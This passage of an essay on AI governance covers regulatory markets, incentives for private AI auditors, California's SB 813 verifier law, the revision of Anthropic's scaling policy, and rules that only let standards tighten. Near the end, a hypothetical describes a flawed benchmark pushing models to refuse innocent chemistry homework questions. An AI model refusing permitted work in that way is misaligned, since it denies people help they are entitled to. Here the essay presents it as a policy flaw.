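Competition can also make certifiers stricter. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points to the agencies that certify kosher food. They compete on reliability, which has led them to train inspectors in food chemistry as well as Jewish law and to add several layers of supervision. Their success depends on consumers who care about the certificate and will stop buying a product without it. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, some organic certifiers also competed to be the strictest before federal rules took effect in 2002, and many people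 then feared that a uniform standard would send producers looking for the most lenient inspector.

The fear about organic food also applies to regulatory markets, because a stricter private regulator has nothing extra to sell if every licence is supposed to guarantee the same outcome. AI certification might resemble kosher certification when the customer bears the risk, such as a hospital buying diagnostic software, but it would probably resemble food auditing when the victims are third parties, as with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

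### Paying private regulators to be careful

The government could try to correct this by paying the private regulators itself. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to compare two ways of doing so. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. The paper's "vigilant incentive" pays the regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour.

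The bounty can fail because it pays nothing to a regulator whose thorough inspections deter violations. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $1 million more than a superficial one, and an AI company behaves safely only if it expects a thorough inspection. Even with a bounty of $3 million, a regulator that inspects thoroughly deters the company, catches nobody and loses $1 million. A regulator that inspects superficially also catches nobody but saves the $1 million, so every regulator inspects superficially and the company takes risks.

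If the vigilant incentive is $3 million, the thorough regulator keeps $2 million after its extra costs. The superficial regulator gets $3 million if the government does not notice what the regulator missed, and nothing if it does. Thorough work pays better as long as the government notices more than a third of these failures.

Bova and colleagues found in simulations that a regulatory market balanced safety against unnecessary restrictions better than direct government regulation when the risks were uncertain. They stress that the government must still be good at monitoring AI companies. Their model leaves out the problem in the food studies, because it assigns each company a regulator instead of letting the company look for a lenient one.

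Hadfield and Clark acknowledge most of these dangers. They note that credit-rating agencies, which failed before the 2008 financial crisis, had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes. They also cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed years of underfunded supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration. A government might find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. But if only two or three companies develop a certain kind of AI, there may not be enough business for several regulators to compete.

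This last objection is serious for the most advanced models, because a private regulator with three possible clients could hardly risk losing one. A regulatory market seems more promising for the many companies that use AI in hiring, banking or medicine, where the government can also check outcomes against ordinary records.

### California's voluntary version

California adopted part of this idea in SB 813, which became law in September 2026. The law creates a category of "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". No developer has to hire a verifier to build, sell or use an AI system in the state.

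The enacted text, as CalMatters reproduces it, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how verifiers can apply, what qualifies them and when they lose their status. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. They may charge market rates but cannot make any part of a fee depend on the result. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but a developer can still switch to a more lenient verifier the next year, as food manufacturers seem to do.

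The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and develop and revise its requirements. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors are likely to know the weaknesses of one another's systems, which should be useful, but they also share an interest in lenient requirements. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature.

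An earlier draft would have given the state a much larger role, with a seven-member commission writing two levels of standard for AI systems. The minimum standard would have established whether a system met the safety, reliability and security requirements of state law. The advanced standard would have identified systems that went well beyond those requirements and used emerging best practices. Independent experts could also have proposed advanced standards.

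| | Draft with a commission | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | A new commission | The Government Operations Agency |
| Standards for AI systems | The commission writes minimum and advanced standards | Working groups help identify standards, and verifiers propose their own methods |
| What the state must review regularly | Standards, procedures and criteria | Requirements and criteria for verifiers |
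| Date of latest revision | The commission publishes it for each standard | No such duty |
| Effect of an audit in court | Relevant but not conclusive | Relevant but not conclusive |

The two levels would have suited Duan's cycle, because developers could have competed to meet the advanced standard and the commission could have raised the minimum once enough of them met it. Under the enacted law, two verifiers may test similar models differently, so their results might not be comparable.

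The law requires the agency to "regularly review" its requirements and criteria and revise them as appropriate when state law, technology, industry standards or best practices change. It sets no interval for these reviews, and nothing expires if the agency is late. The duty also doesn't directly cover the verifiers' own tests. Verifiers must summarise their standards and methods in an annual report to the agency and the legislature, so officials could notice that a test had become outdated, but they would have to look for it.

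An even older version of California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve verifiers for renewable three-year periods, which would have worked like an expiry date. It would also have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, and so a strong reason to seek certification. Trout and colleagues warn that legal protection of this kind can lock in a standard that is premature, slow to change or easy to game. A later draft avoided this danger by reducing the defence to a presumption that certified developers had taken reasonable care, but this also gave developers less reason to take part.

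### Revising in the wrong direction

All these methods make a standard easier to change, and therefore easier to weaken. A company or government under commercial pressure may weaken it and call the change an update.

A recent example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company introduced in 2023 as a voluntary commitment to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it published a comprehensive rewrite. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on public plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports.

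Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would continue and set the pace of development. The argument is reasonable if the others would in fact continue. It also fits the purpose of a revisable policy, since a company that learns that keeping a promise would do harm should be able to change it.

Critics also had good reason to worry. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would set a company back, as it would in a close race with competitors. The new condition depends heavily on Anthropic's own judgement of how far ahead it is. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Other companies may also conclude that they can make ambitious promises and withdraw them later, which would make all such promises less informative.

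The main problem is that the company bound by the policy could also rewrite it. Anthropic may have been right about the effects of pausing alone, but it did not need an outside body's agreement to change the policy. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, a country could not release itself from a limit just because it found the limit inconvenient.

Easy revision can also discourage investment. Suppose a company can develop a safety filter for $50 million and expects to sell $20 million worth a year for five years, as long as the law requires such filters. If the requirement stays in place for all five years, sales will total $100 million. If there is a 40 per cent chance each year after the first that the government will abolish the requirement, expected sales fall to about $46 million, which is less than the filter would cost to develop.

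This is an argument against unpredictable revision more than revision itself. If developers expect the limit to tighten on known dates, a company with an unusually good filter can expect to gain customers. Frequent small changes to the test are more harmful, because the company may have to keep adapting its product without making anyone safer.

### Rules that can only become stricter

One way to keep a standard from being weakened is to allow only changes that make it stricter. Under American energy law, once the Department of Energy has set an efficiency standard for a household appliance, the department may not replace it with a weaker one. Investors can rely on the standard, and manufacturers have less to gain from lobbying for its repeal, since they would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

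A rule that standards can only be tightened makes sense only if the original requirement was sound. California improved its furniture standard by dropping the open-flame test for foam, and NIST improved its password guidance by dropping regular password changes, though both looked like relaxations. If California had been allowed only to tighten its rules, flame retardant makers could have argued that removing the test was illegal.

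What counts as "stricter" is even less clear for AI. Suppose a law limits harmful answers to 2 per cent, and researchers later find that a tenth of the test's requests are innocent questions about chemistry. A model that answers only those questions and refuses everything else would fail, because the test would count 10 per cent of its responses as harmful. Removing the innocent questions would let more models pass, so a competitor could challenge the correction as a weakening of the standard. Until the test was corrected, developers would have to make their models refuse students' homework questions.

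The US Clean Water Act is more flexible. It generally prevents regulators from relaxing the pollution limits in a factory's permit when they renew it, with exceptions for cases such as technical mistakes and some new information. An AI law could similarly let the regulator tighten a limit after ordinary notice, but relax one only after independent researchers had confirmed that the limit was wrong and published their evidence. This would slow honest corrections, and firms would still argue about what counted as an error. But a similar rule would still have let California drop its flame test, because federal laboratories had already published the evidence.
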